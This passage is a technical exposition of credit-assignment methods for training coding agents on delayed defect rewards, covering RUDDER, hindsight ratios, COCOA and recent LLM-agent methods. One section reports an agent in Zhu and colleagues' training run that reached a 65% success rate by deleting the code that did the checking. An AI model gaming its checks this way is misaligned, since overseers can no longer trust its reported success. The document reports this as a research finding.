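The number of trajectories needed depends heavily on the form of the reward. Ren and Xie also study an "all-success" objective, where a trajectory earns 1 only if every step succeeds. Some problems with this objective need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, which is about a trillion for 40 steps. This could happen when each step offers a right and a wrong action and the data come from an agent that chooses at random, because only about one trajectory in $2^H$ succeeds.

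One bad step can spoil a change, as in an all-success problem, but 98% of changes are clean, so successes are plentiful. When each step rarely goes wrong, the chance that something goes wrong is also close to the sum of the separate chances, and the better guarantees need this additive form. The trillion figure is therefore a poor guide to late defects, except perhaps where a mistake matters only in combination with others.

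An agent that gathers new data as it learns faces similar limits. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give a method for this setting, and the number of samples it needs also grows as a power of the number of steps. But they construct a problem with only two steps in which learning from outcomes alone takes exponentially more samples than learning from rewards at each step. They also show that fitting a reward function first and then choosing a policy to maximize it can fail completely, because the policy may never collect the data that would expose the function's mistakes. A trainer who builds a defect predictor once and then trains against it takes a similar risk.

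### What training on tests costs now

Two published training runs show how many samples current methods use even when the reward arrives within minutes or hours. The H200 is an Nvidia processor for AI work.

| | Golubev and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The tests pass | The build succeeds |
| Attempts per problem | 10 | 4 |
| Attempts per round | 3,000, later 1,000 | 32 |
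| Rounds | More than 100 | 1,000 |
| Hardware | 128 H200s | 8 H200s |
| Success rate before and after | 20% and 39% | 17% and 24% |

Golubev and colleagues' run therefore took more than 100,000 attempts, and Zhu and colleagues' run took about 32,000. The success rates aren't comparable because they come from different problems.

Running the code takes up much of the time each attempt needs. At LinkedIn, a run of the full repair system took about four hours, half of it spent building and checking the program. That was too slow for reinforcement learning, so Zhu and colleagues trained in a simplified version, using only problems whose first build took under 100 seconds. The improvement from this training hardly carried over to the full system. Longer tasks are even more expensive. At SWE-Milestone's $88 per pass, a round of 1,000 attempts would cost $88,000.

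Neither run measures how much flaky tests hurt training. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed the tasks with inconsistent results, one of the filters that reduced their 21,336 tasks to 7,249. This reliably catches a test that fails falsely 10% of the time, but a test that fails falsely 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50 runs. If such a test remains, about one in ten groups of ten correct attempts will contain a false failure. When there is just one, that attempt gets an advantage of −3, in a group the trainer would otherwise have discarded.

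Zhu and colleagues' agent learned to rerun failed builds because the builds were unreliable and a second attempt sometimes succeeded. More training did not make up for a weak reward. After 3,000 rounds the success rate reached 65%, but the agent got there by deleting the code that did the checking.

Neither run trained on defects found months later, and the user responses that Cursor trains on mostly arrive within an hour. Even the smaller of the two runs made more attempts than the 26,000 changes needed for the comparison with label errors, but those attempts took place in copies of a repository, where the trainer could start another at any time. Each of the 26,000 changes has to be one that someone merged and used, and together they would show only whether the defect rate had halved.

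## Spreading a late reward over an agent's steps by return decomposition

Once someone has traced the failure to change A, the trainer has a single penalty and a trajectory of perhaps 40 steps. *Return decomposition* divides the penalty among the steps. It trains a second model, the *predictor*, to estimate the final return from the trajectory so far, and gives each step the change in that estimate as its reward.

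### How RUDDER redistributes a return

The method began with RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed for tasks whose reward comes only at the end. Let $\hat g_t$ be the predicted return after step $t$, and $\hat g_0$ the prediction before the first step. Step $t$ receives

$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

In the sum of these rewards, every prediction except the first and last cancels, which leaves $\hat g_T - \hat g_0$. To get back to the actual return $G$, RUDDER includes the starting prediction in the first step's reward and pays the final prediction error as an extra reward after the last step:

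$$\hat g_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}) + (G - \hat g_T) = G$$

Every trajectory keeps its original total reward, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policy is still the best. This holds even when the predictor is poor, because the last term makes up for its errors. Training still isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues say such a guarantee is difficult to prove.

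A good predictor makes learning faster. The researchers call a redistribution *optimal* if, after any step, the rewards still to come average zero. For that, the expected reward of each step must equal the change in the true expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = q(s_t,a_t) - q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The reward is then no longer delayed, so a trainer can judge an action by averaging its immediate reward, without noise from later events.

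RUDDER's predictor is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives its training loss in a compact form, with $c$ as a constant:

$$(\hat g_T - G)^2 + \frac{c}{T}\sum_{t}(\hat g_t - G)^2$$

The second term encourages early predictions. Without it, the predictor could wait until the last step to predict accurately, and that step would then get all the credit. A similar problem arises if later states repeat earlier information. Suppose an agent picks up a key that it needs for a door much later. If every later state shows that the agent has the key, the predictor can rely on the last state alone, and picking up the key gets no credit. RUDDER therefore gives the predictor the differences between consecutive states, where the key appears only once. A coding agent that prints its whole edit before submitting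 could cause the same problem, since the missing check would be visible in the printout and the printing step might get the blame.

### Change A, step by step

Let the return be −1 if a change causes a late defect and 0 if it doesn't. The predicted return is then minus the predicted chance of a defect.

| Point in the trajectory | Predicted chance of a late defect | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | |
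| The agent leaves out the check | 6% | −0.04 |
| The agent adds a test | 1% | +0.05 |
| The defect surfaces anyway | | −0.99 |

Including the starting −0.02, the rewards add up to −1. The test runs the function only on ordinary input, so it doesn't catch the missing check. The predicted chance still falls because, in this example, changes with tests usually have fewer defects.

We can work out from the same numbers what including the check would have earned. Suppose, as before, that this policy leaves out such a check 30% of the time. If the predictions are right on average, the chance must average 2% across the policy's choices, so including the check lowers it to about 0.3% and earns about 0.017. A policy-gradient update needs the gap between the two choices, which is about 0.057.

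### The unexplained 0.99

Most of A's penalty is in the last row, the remainder that the predictions did not cover. If the 1% prediction is right, 99 out of 100 such changes end with a remainder of +0.01 and one ends with −0.99, so the average is zero and the remainder is only noise. If these changes actually have a 5% defect rate, the remainder averages −0.04, which is the gap between the predicted and actual rates.

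Methods differ in what they do with it:

| Treatment | Leaving out the check | Adding the test | Submitting the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the remainder at the end | −0.04 | +0.05 | −0.99 |
| Drop the remainder | −0.04 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Keep the full penalty at the end | −0.04 | +0.05 | −1.00 |
| Add the full penalty to every step | −1.04 | −0.95 | −1.00 |

RUDDER and *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) both use the first treatment. The latter trains conversational agents and gives the final turn the return minus the credit already assigned. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) drops the remainder by training the policy on the learned step rewards alone. *AttnSR* (2026) keeps the whole outcome reward at the last step and adds signed rewards to the earlier ones. *SWE-MILE* (Cui,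 Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which corresponds to the last row, adds step credit to an outcome advantage that all steps share.

When the remainder is given at the end, how much of it reaches the earlier steps depends on how the trainer judges each step. If the trainer uses only the step's own reward, none of the remainder reaches them. If it uses the sum of the step's own and all later rewards, leaving out the check gets −0.98 and adding the test gets −0.94, which are so close that the redistribution has hardly helped. An eligibility trace with $\lambda = 0.9$ is a compromise that gives a step 20 places before the end about 12% of the remainder, or −0.12.

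For the Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead shifted weight back to the original reward as the final prediction got worse, and they ignored the redistribution if the error exceeded 20% of the largest possible error. Applied to each software change separately, this rule would use the redistribution for nearly every clean change and ignore it for nearly every defective one.

Rare defects cause this difficulty even when the predictor is informative. In the complaint example, 110 of the old policy's 200 defective changes had a predicted defect rate of 11%, and the other 90 had a predicted rate of 1%. The predictions account for only 13 of the 200 units of penalty, so dropping the remainder discards 187 units. Passing the whole remainder back to every step restores most of the noise.

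A trainer could leave the remainder out of the policy update and use it to check the predictor. Among 400 changes with a predicted defect rate of 1%, about four should turn out to be defective. If 20 do, the predictor is missing something important, and the trainer should retrain it before using it again.

### RUDDER's results from 2018 and 2019

On the artificial tasks, RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay grew. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed.

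| Task and delay in steps | RUDDER | Whole returns | Temporal-difference learning | Best reward-shaping method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice, 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 | |
| The Choice, 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 | |
| Trace-Back, 6 | 996 | | 14,720 | 4,036 |
| Trace-Back, 20 | 1,049 | | 186,874 | 35,852 |

*Reward shaping* adds rewards for intermediate progress but keeps the original reward, so the learner still has to pass the late reward back to earlier steps. On The Choice, RUDDER's lead over learning from whole returns grew from about 3 times to 13 times. The researchers suggest this growth is exponential, but over this range it is closer to proportional.

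They then tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games by adding it to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In Bowling, where points arrive only after a whole turn, the predictor assigned credit to the moves that steered the ball, and the final score rose from 56 to 192. In Venture, where the player scores by collecting treasure, it assigned credit for entering a room that contained treasure, and the score rose from 820 to 1,350.

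The researchers had chosen these two games, along with Solaris and Seaquest, because delayed rewards matter in them. Over all 52 games, RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 and plain PPO in 23. In Hero, the predictor rewarded actions that did not help, and RUDDER scored 15,068 to PPO's 32,383. In Qbert, the predictor overfitted to the first levels, and RUDDER scored 16,631 to PPO's 28,763. Each agent trained on 200 million frames, far more experience than a repository can supply.

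### Other ways to divide a return

Later methods mostly change how the step rewards are learned. Lin and colleagues describe several of them before presenting their own.

The simplest method, IRCR, spreads the return evenly. A's trajectory has 40 steps, so each gets −0.025. IRCR distinguishes between actions by averaging over many trajectories, so an action that appears in many bad trajectories and few good ones ends up with a low average. Since two coding trajectories almost never reach the same state, an action would rarely repeat often enough for this to work.

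Least-squares decomposition, which Jia and colleagues analysed, fits step rewards so that their sum is as close as possible to the return. It has to process every step of a trajectory at once, which is computationally demanding when trajectories are long.

Randomized return decomposition (RRD) reduces that computation by using a random subset of the steps. If it draws 8 of 40, it multiplies the sum of their rewards by five and compares the result with the return. Drawing all 40 steps gives ordinary least squares, while drawing one gives uniform spreading. Small subsets take less computation but assign credit less precisely. A draw of 8 misses the step that left out the check 80% of the time, and the fit then assigns the blame to the drawn steps.

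Lin and colleagues' own method, Diaster, cuts a trajectory $\tau$ in two at a random point $c$. It trains a function $\hat R$ to score the parts so that

$$\hat R(\tau_{0:c}) + \hat R(\tau_{c:T}) \approx G$$

Each cut leaves only two pieces to credit, and a trajectory can be cut in many places, so it provides many training examples. The reward for a step is the score of the trajectory up to and including that step, minus the score up to the previous step. A second network learns the average of these differences for each state and action, and the policy trains on its output. Lin and colleagues report that Diaster learned faster and performed better than earlier decomposition methods on simulated robots and mazes.

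The scores can depend on combinations of steps within each part. But if the cut falls between leaving out the check and a later correction, the function has to score them separately.

Causal variants of return decomposition are designed to identify which features of a state and action produce the reward, and to ignore the rest. This is sensible for late defects but hard to do from past trajectories alone, because a feature that causes defects can look the same in the data as one that merely occurs alongside them.

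### Redistribution inside a language model's reasoning

Researchers have since applied *return decomposition* to language models. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists three methods as direct descendants of RUDDER. RED assigns credit to individual tokens, SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate an agent's progress, and IGPO rewards a gain in information.

The closest descendant to report in detail is by Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, whose co-authors include one of RUDDER's. It redistributes the reward over a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and needs no separate predictor:

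1. The model writes its reasoning and answer to a problem with a known solution.
2. The program splits the reasoning at line breaks and similar markers. It then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain about what to write next, until it has the desired number.
3. After each segment, the program calculates how probable the model finds the correct answer at that point, and how probable it finds a reference solution that leads there.
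4. Each segment gets the increase or decrease in these two probabilities. The program then normalises the results.

If the probability of the correct answer rises from 20% to 60% after a segment, the part of the segment's credit that comes from this rise is 0.4 before normalisation. The model only has to process the existing text, which takes much less compute than generating several continuations from every segment to see how often they succeed.

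The method is known to underestimate the value of reasoning that is heading for a different but equally good solution. Ielanskyi and colleagues warn that the estimates could even be nonsensical for problems with several very different solutions, which they expect to be rare in mathematics but which are common in programming.

A has no reference solution until day 125, when the fix provides a corrected function. A trainer could then calculate how probable the corrected function was after each step of the stored trajectory. A sharp fall in that probability might identify the step that went wrong, or it might only mean that the agent had chosen another sound design, such as making the function's callers filter out empty input.

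### Step rewards for coding agents

SWE-MILE works with coding agents directly but replaces the learned predictor with a hand-written progress score. Each step's reward is the change in that score. Finding a relevant file's path in a search raises the score a little, and reading the file raises it more, but rereading the file doesn't change it. Repairing a failing test also raises the score, while breaking a passing test lowers it.

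Running the tests after every edit would normally slow the agent down. Cui and colleagues repeat each edit in a second copy of the repository and run the tests there while the agent carries on. Over 9,600 attempts, this added only about 2 seconds of waiting on average. They report substantial improvements in fixing issues and building whole repositories.

SWE-MILE would not have helped with A on day 0, because no test covered empty input. Even with the test from day 125, it would reward a step that added the check but would not penalize the step that left it out. The test fails before the function exists and still fails after the function is written without the check, so the score doesn't change. A learned predictor can penalize the omission, because its prediction already includes the chance that the agent will add the check and can fall when the agent doesn't.

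There is some evidence that it matters which steps get the credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole trajectory with credit for single steps, and relies more on step credit where the agent's output was less predictable. A small model trained this way completed 96.9% of simulated household tasks. Randomly shuffling the mixing scores among the steps of each trajectory reduced the completion rate to 88.5%. Both figures come from single training runs, and the researchers chose the best-scoring version of each model, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

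### Training a predictor on late defects

In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, only 60 have defects that surface during the waiting period. These labels may be enough if the trainer already suspects that missing checks matter. Telling a defect rate of 6% from 0.3% takes roughly 140 changes of each kind if every defect is known, and roughly 500 if 30% are, by the earlier sample-size formula. But a predictor has to learn which features matter. If it tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to affect the defect rate by chance.

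Oversampling the defective trajectories, as RUDDER does with episodes that it predicts badly, gives the predictor more chances to learn from each one, but it also inflates the predictions. If half of the training examples are defective, the starting prediction is 50% instead of 2%, and the trainer must convert the predictions back before calculating rewards.

Some methods need fewer labels. *T2SPO* (2026) estimates an agent's progress by comparing it with past successful trajectories, using a statistical model that needs no further training. There are plenty of clean changes to compare with, but being close to finishing a task is a weak sign of whether the code has a hidden defect. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a pretrained language model to divide a whole conversation's score among its turns. A trainer could use such a model to divide A's penalty, though the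 division would be only as good as the model's understanding of the trajectory.

Label errors also spread further with a predictor than without one. Missing the same share of every kind of defect still only shrinks the signal. For example, if only 30% of each kind is found, the penalty for leaving out the check falls from 0.04 to 0.012.

False blame is worse. The method that correctly traces 48 of the 60 known defects blames 12 harmless changes for the rest. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 changes tidy up old code and are no more defective than other changes, but receive all 12 false accusations. Their measured defect rate is then about 2.9%, compared with 0.5% for the others. Without a predictor, the trainer wrongly penalises only 12 trajectories, but with a predictor it penalises every agent that starts tidying code by about 0.023, including agents that nobody has ever blamed for a defect.

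Even with correct labels, a predictor can penalize features that are merely correlated with defects. Suppose a fifth of tasks are hard and lead to a defect 5% of the time, while the rest do so 1.25% of the time, regardless of edit size. Hard tasks usually need large edits, so a predictor without information about the task will penalize a large edit by 0.03 and reward a small one by 0.0075. On a hard task, the agent can then increase its reward by 0.0375 by writing less code, perhaps by leaving out error handling, without reducing the risk of a defect.

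The remainder would cancel this gain. On hard tasks, small edits have a predicted defect rate of 1.25% and an actual rate of 5%, so their remainder averages −0.0375. A trainer who drops the remainder, or assigns it only to the last step, loses that correction. Giving the predictor the task description is a better remedy, because the prediction for a hard task then starts at 5% and a large edit brings no extra penalty.

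Changing the suspected step and rerunning the agent from there is a more direct test. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) runs an alternative branch of a coding agent's trajectory in the real environment and uses the difference in return as a training signal. For A, the trainer could go back to the step that wrote the function, add the check, let the agent continue and run the test from day 125. A smaller edit without the check would still fail the test. Since every branch needs a new run, the predictor could choose which few of the 40 steps to try first.

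## Judging past steps by the known outcome: hindsight methods

Return decomposition goes forward through a trajectory and measures how each step changes the predicted outcome, while a *hindsight method* starts from the known outcome. Once someone has traced the failure to change A, the trainer can check which of A's steps are unusually common in changes that end in a defect.

### The hindsight ratio

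Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare two probabilities of the same action. One is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the policy gave action $a$ in situation $s$ when it chose. The other is the hindsight probability $h(a \mid s, Y)$, the probability that the policy had taken $a$, given that outcome $Y$ followed. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$h(a \mid s, Y) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(Y \mid s, a)}{P(Y \mid s)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{h(a \mid s, Y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(Y \mid s, a)}{P(Y \mid s)}$$

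The ratio on the left therefore equals the probability of the outcome after the action, divided by the outcome's overall probability. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the outcome.

To keep the arithmetic round, suppose that the agent now leaves out the check in 20% of cases, not the 30% assumed earlier. The overall defect rate is still 2%, and 60% of the changes that end in a defect lack the check. Among 10,000 changes, that gives:

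| | Defective | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check left out | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |
| Check included | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The ratio for leaving out the check is 60% / 20% = 3, so the defect rate after leaving it out is 3 × 2% = 6%. The ratio for including the check is 40% / 80% = 0.5, so the defect rate after including it is 0.5 × 2% = 1%. If a defect earns −1 and a clean change earns 0, leaving out the check has an advantage of −0.04 and including it has an advantage of +0.01. A perfect predictor in return decomposition would assign the same credit.

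Harutyunyan and colleagues use the ratio to assign credit to actions in a single trajectory. In one version, an action in a trajectory with return $Z$ gets credit $(1 - \pi/h)\,Z$. The table compares this with the ordinary method, which subtracts the average return, −0.02, from the actual return.

| Step | Ordinary credit if defective | Ordinary credit if clean | Hindsight credit if defective | Hindsight credit if clean | Average, both methods |
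|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the check | −0.98 | +0.02 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Includes the check | −0.98 | +0.02 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Reformats a comment | −0.98 | +0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods agree on average, but the ordinary method penalizes the reformatting every time it happens to occur in a defective change, and needs thousands of clean changes to offset the penalties. The hindsight method assigns the reformatting no credit or blame. The +1.00 is right on average, even though it rewards a step in a change that failed. The check made a defect less likely, and the change failed for some other reason.

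The ratio can't identify mistakes that the agent always makes. If the agent always leaves out the check, the hindsight and original probabilities of doing so are both 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the omission gets no blame. Return decomposition has the same weakness, because its starting prediction already includes such mistakes. Someone has to introduce examples that include the check before either method can penalise leaving it out.

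Hard tasks can bias a hindsight method just as they bias a return predictor. Suppose a fifth of tasks produce half of all defects, and the agent writes large edits on those tasks and no others. Large edits then get a ratio of 2.5 even if edit size has no effect. Using the policy's probability of a large edit on that particular task brings the ratio back to 1.

### COCOA: choosing what counts as the outcome

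Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe a version that conditions on a future state, but a detailed state causes trouble for code. Suppose the agent gives A's function a name it would choose 10% of the time. If the "outcome" is the whole program as it stood on day 121, it includes that name, so the name's hindsight probability is 100% and its ratio is 10. The missing check, which is also in the program, gets a ratio of only 5. Over enough changes these errors cancel, because the same name also appears in clean programs, but they may not cancel with only a few dozen known defects.

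Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, conditions on the rewarding event instead of the full state. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* credits this change with reducing spurious credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives the contribution of an action as

$$w(a) = \frac{P(U \mid s, a)}{P(U \mid s)} - 1$$

where $U$ is an encoding of the outcome, typically just the reward. With "a late defect" as $U$, leaving out the check contributes +2, including it −0.5 and the function's name 0. Multiplying by the expected penalty of −0.02 gives the same −0.04 and +0.01 as before.

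A trainer could choose a somewhat more specific $U$. If 1% of changes fail for unrelated reasons, about 20 of the 120 defective changes without the check would have failed anyway, and the missing check caused the other 100. For "a crash on empty input", all 100 cases lack the check, so the missing check's contribution is +4. For all other defects, 20 of 100 cases lack the check, which is the usual share, so its contribution is 0. But someone then has to label each defect by kind, and each kind has fewer examples.

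*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* rates COCOA against five properties. COCOA gives zero credit to actions with no causal effect, but it can also give zero credit to actions that do have an effect. For example, an action that prevents some defects and causes as many others leaves the defect rate unchanged, so it would get no credit. COCOA's credits also need not add up to the total return.

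### Subtracting luck

A's author had a bad habit but was also unlucky, since many functions without such a check never receive an empty input. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a girl who plays soccer badly but wins because a teammate she has never met turns out to be excellent. An ordinary baseline is the return expected with an average teammate, so the win exceeds it and reinforces her mistakes. Their solution is a *future-conditional baseline*, the return expected given what is learned later, which here is the teammate's skill. A win was likely with such a strong teammate, so her own play gets almost no credit.

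In a repository, whoever writes the callers corresponds to the teammate. Suppose 10% of functions later get a caller that can pass empty input, and in those functions a missing check causes a defect half the time. Every change also has a 1% chance of causing some other defect.

| | Defect rate without the check | Defect rate with the check | Average, used as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risky caller arrives (10%) | 51% | 1% | 11% |
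| No risky caller (90%) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All changes | 6% | 1% | 2% |

A clean change without the check used to receive +0.02 credit, as if it had been good work. It now receives +0.01 if no risky caller arrived, the same as any other change in that situation. A change with the check that survives a risky caller receives +0.11. The average credit for each action stays the same.

Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a baseline never increases the variance of the advantage. Here it reduces the variance only slightly, from 0.0196 to 0.0187, because most changes stay clean even with a risky caller. The method helps more when the reward depends heavily on other people's work. In the earlier example of a trainer who counts every defect in the repository for four months, 50 other changes account for about 98% of the variance. A baseline that included the defects in those changes would remove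 nearly all of it, but the trainer would need to know which defects came from those changes, which is itself an attribution problem.

### When later authors react to the code

The proof requires the later information to be independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent acted. The teammate's skill meets this condition because the soccer player did not cause it. Code written after a change can violate it, because programmers read the functions they call and the change can affect what they write.

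Suppose a function with the check raises a clear error on empty input, so anyone who writes a caller notices and filters out empty inputs. Risky callers now appear only for functions without the check, again for 10% of them. The defect rates are still 6% without the check and 1% with it. But every function with a risky caller now lacks the check, so the baseline for that group is −0.51, the same as the average result of leaving the check out there. The average credit for leaving it out falls from −0.04 to zero, because the baseline subtracts the harm from risky callers as if it were bad luck, even though the agent's mistake let those callers appear.

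Mesnard and colleagues also give a corrected estimate for later information $\Phi$ that does depend on the action. It multiplies the baseline by $\pi(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s, \Phi)$. This again requires estimating a hindsight probability, and the weighting can add noise. The correction also requires that $\Phi$ never rule out an action the policy could have taken. In this example $\Phi$ does rule one out, because a risky caller means that the check was missing.

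Some later events in a repository are probably independent of the original change, such as GitHub changing its interface or a company buying a better bug finder that it runs on everything. Callers, edits to the same file and bug reports about the feature may not be independent of it. Even the amount of use may not be, because people use good code more. A trainer can partly test for independence on old records. If 20% of all functions lack the check, the share should also be 20% both among functions that got a risky caller and among those that did not.

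The condition is easier to meet by design. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains two models that solve problems together, a Thinker and a solver. To judge the Thinker, it samples an answer from the solver alone, without the Thinker's current output, so the baseline can't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Replaying a repository's history has a similar advantage, because the recorded later changes are the same for every new attempt at A's task and so can't depend on any of those attempts.

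### Hindsight for language-model agents

Estimating a hindsight probability is hard when an action can be any text the model could write. Four methods from 2026 address this. HCAPO, RELACE and GraphHCA add credit for each step to the GRPO advantage that the whole trajectory shares, while TriGRPO creates extra attempts and scores them separately.

**HCAPO** (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) puts the final outcome into the model's prompt and has the model score the actions it already took. This needs no new text and no second model. But HCAPO divides each score by the trajectory's average hindsight score instead of the action's original probability. Suppose opening a file had a probability of 90% both before and after the model learned of a defect, while leaving out the check went from 20% to 60%. The true ratios are 1 and 3. If the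 trajectory's average score is 60%, HCAPO gives 1.5 and 1, so the harmless step gets more of the blame.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) corrects this by scoring each action with and without the outcome in the prompt. The method divides one score by the other, scales the ratios to average 1 within a trajectory and clips them to between 0.8 and 1.2. It then compares the weighted returns of actions that different attempts took in matching states. In a test on a simulated web shop, the full method had a success rate of 79.4%, against 75.8% when using only the hindsight score. Clipping keeps training stable, but it would reduce the missing check's ratio from 3 to 1.2.

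*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) scores states instead of actions. If an action always leads to the same next state, its hindsight ratio is the chance of success from that next state divided by the chance from the current one. The method merges identical states from eight attempts into a graph and estimates each state's chance of success from the attempts that passed through it. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of that chance, so the method is closely related to return decomposition. When only one transition leaves a state, the step gets no credit of its own. Coding trajectories almost never share a state, so for a coding agent the method would mostly reduce to plain GRPO.

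**TriGRPO** (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*) uses successful attempts to choose which actions to try next. When an attempt reaches a state that a successful attempt also visited, and is about to take a different action, TriGRPO starts a second branch with the successful action and compares the two results. The model learns the successful action by imitation, and the rest of the new branch gets only the difference between the two results as its credit. Zhao and colleagues prove that replacing an action with one drawn from successful attempts raises the chance of success by $\operatorname{Var}[q]/p$ on average, where $q$ is the chance of success after each action and $p$ is the overall chance of success.

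That formula shows that nearly all the information about late defects is in the defective changes. With the running numbers, drawing actions from clean changes would lower the defect rate only from 2% to 1.96%, a gain of 0.0004 divided by 0.98. The gain is small because 98% of changes are clean, so their actions are almost the same as those drawn from all changes. Actions drawn from defective changes would have a defect rate of 4%.

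All four research teams tested their methods on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a potato and putting it on a table. The success rates in the table are for models with 7 billion parameters unless marked otherwise.

| Method | ALFWorld, GRPO and method | Second task, GRPO and method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% and 91.4% | Web shop: 66.1% and 73.8% | 8.3% of training time |
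| RELACE | 83.3% and 97.7% | Web shop: 75.0% and 82.3% | 8.0% of training time (1.5 billion parameters) |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% and 96.9% | Web shop: 75.4% and 82.4% | 0.06% of training time |
| TriGRPO | 77.6% and 93.8% | Multi-step search questions: 31.8% and 38.3% (3 billion parameters) | About 15% fewer tokens than GRPO |

The gains over GRPO are large but not comparable with one another, because GRPO's score on ALFWorld ranges from 73.4% to 83.3% in these papers. The gains are smaller over methods that already give credit step by step. HCAPO beats one of them, GiGPO, by 0.6 points on ALFWorld, well within the variation between HCAPO's training runs. GraphHCA beats the strongest such method by 2.8 points at this model size and by 4.7 points with the smaller model.

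Part of TriGRPO's gain comes from comparing each attempt with past results on related tasks, rather than from hindsight. Removing that comparison lowered a mid-sized model's score on ALFWorld by 11.9 points, while removing the credit from hindsight branches lowered it by 4.0.

### What a potato task can't test

Episodes in RELACE's experiments last at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in the web shop, which is a reasonable test of finding the right step among the 40 in A's trajectory. But a complete training round on the web shop, including the attempts, outcomes and update, took 86 seconds on average. The agents never had to wait for a result, nobody built on their work before it arrived, and nobody had to find out which agent was responsible. Success and failure were also both common. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon in *The Horizon Gap* as the number of decisions it requires.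 "Long-horizon" has the same meaning in these papers, so none of the four results is evidence about delays of months.

The scoring methods would also need changes to handle defects. RELACE's hindsight prompt replaces the agent's task with an instruction to reach the final observation. For A, that would amount to asking a model to write a function that crashes. The model might write an obvious error and rate an innocent-looking omission as unlikely. A better prompt would describe the crash as something that happened later to code that was meant to work, though nobody has shown that a model's scores would then match real defect rates. *From Reasoning to Agentic* makes the related objection to HCAPO that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. Chakrabarti and Indurthi likewise describe their scores as relevance, not causation.

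The sign of the reward also matters, because in RELACE a trajectory with a return of 0 has a weighted return of 0 at every step, whatever the hindsight scores. If clean changes received a reward of 1 and defective ones 0, the scores for A's own steps would not affect its weighted returns. Giving defective changes a reward of −1 and clean ones 0 avoids this.

### Hindsight or return decomposition?

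For one habit the trainer already suspects, the two approaches need the same number of labelled defects, because both use the same table, in different directions. Of 60 known defects, about 36 should lack the check. The uncertainty in that share puts the ratio between 2.4 and 3.6, which is enough to act on.

When the trainer doesn't know which steps to suspect, a hindsight model needs more data than a return predictor. It has to learn how likely every possible edit is among changes that end in a defect, while a return predictor learns only one number for each point in a trajectory. If an action occurs in 1% of changes and triples the defect rate, there is a 16% chance that none of the changes behind the 60 known defects includes it. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning hindsight probabilities from limited data as an open question. A prompted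 language model can score A's steps without other defects to learn from, but the credit then depends on the model's judgment and not on data.

Hindsight methods handle rare outcomes better than return decomposition does, provided the ratio is accurate. In the earlier example, return decomposition explained almost none of A's penalty and left a remainder of −0.99 to assign. The hindsight formula gives −0.67 to the step that left out the check and nothing to irrelevant steps, so there is no remainder to assign. Missing labels don't change the ratio if all kinds of defect are equally likely to be discovered. If only 30% of each kind is discovered, 36 of the 60 known defects come from changes without the check and the ratio is still 3, whereas the predicted defect rates fall by 70%. Uneven discovery does change the ratio. If 40% of defects from changes without the check are discovered but only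 15% of the others, 48 of the 60 known defects come from changes without the check and the ratio rises to 4.

An inaccurate ratio can make the credit badly wrong, however. If an action had a probability of 10% and the hindsight model wrongly estimates it at 1% among defective changes, the action gets a credit of +9 each time it appears in a defective change. Return decomposition doesn't divide by a small number, and it can't give a single step a reward that large when its predictions stay between 0 and −1.

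Wrong attribution distorts the predictor and the hindsight formula by the same amount on average. In the earlier case, tracing is right for 48 of 60 defects, and all 12 false accusations fall on the 500 changes that tidy up old code. Tidying then appears in 5% of all changes but 24% of the supposed defects, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio for leaving out the check falls to about 2.6, so tidying looks worse even though it is harmless. The predictor spreads the resulting penalty over all 500 tidying changes, at about −0.023 each. The hindsight formula assigns −0.79 to each of the roughly 14 tidying changes blamed for a defect and nothing to the rest, which comes to the same total.

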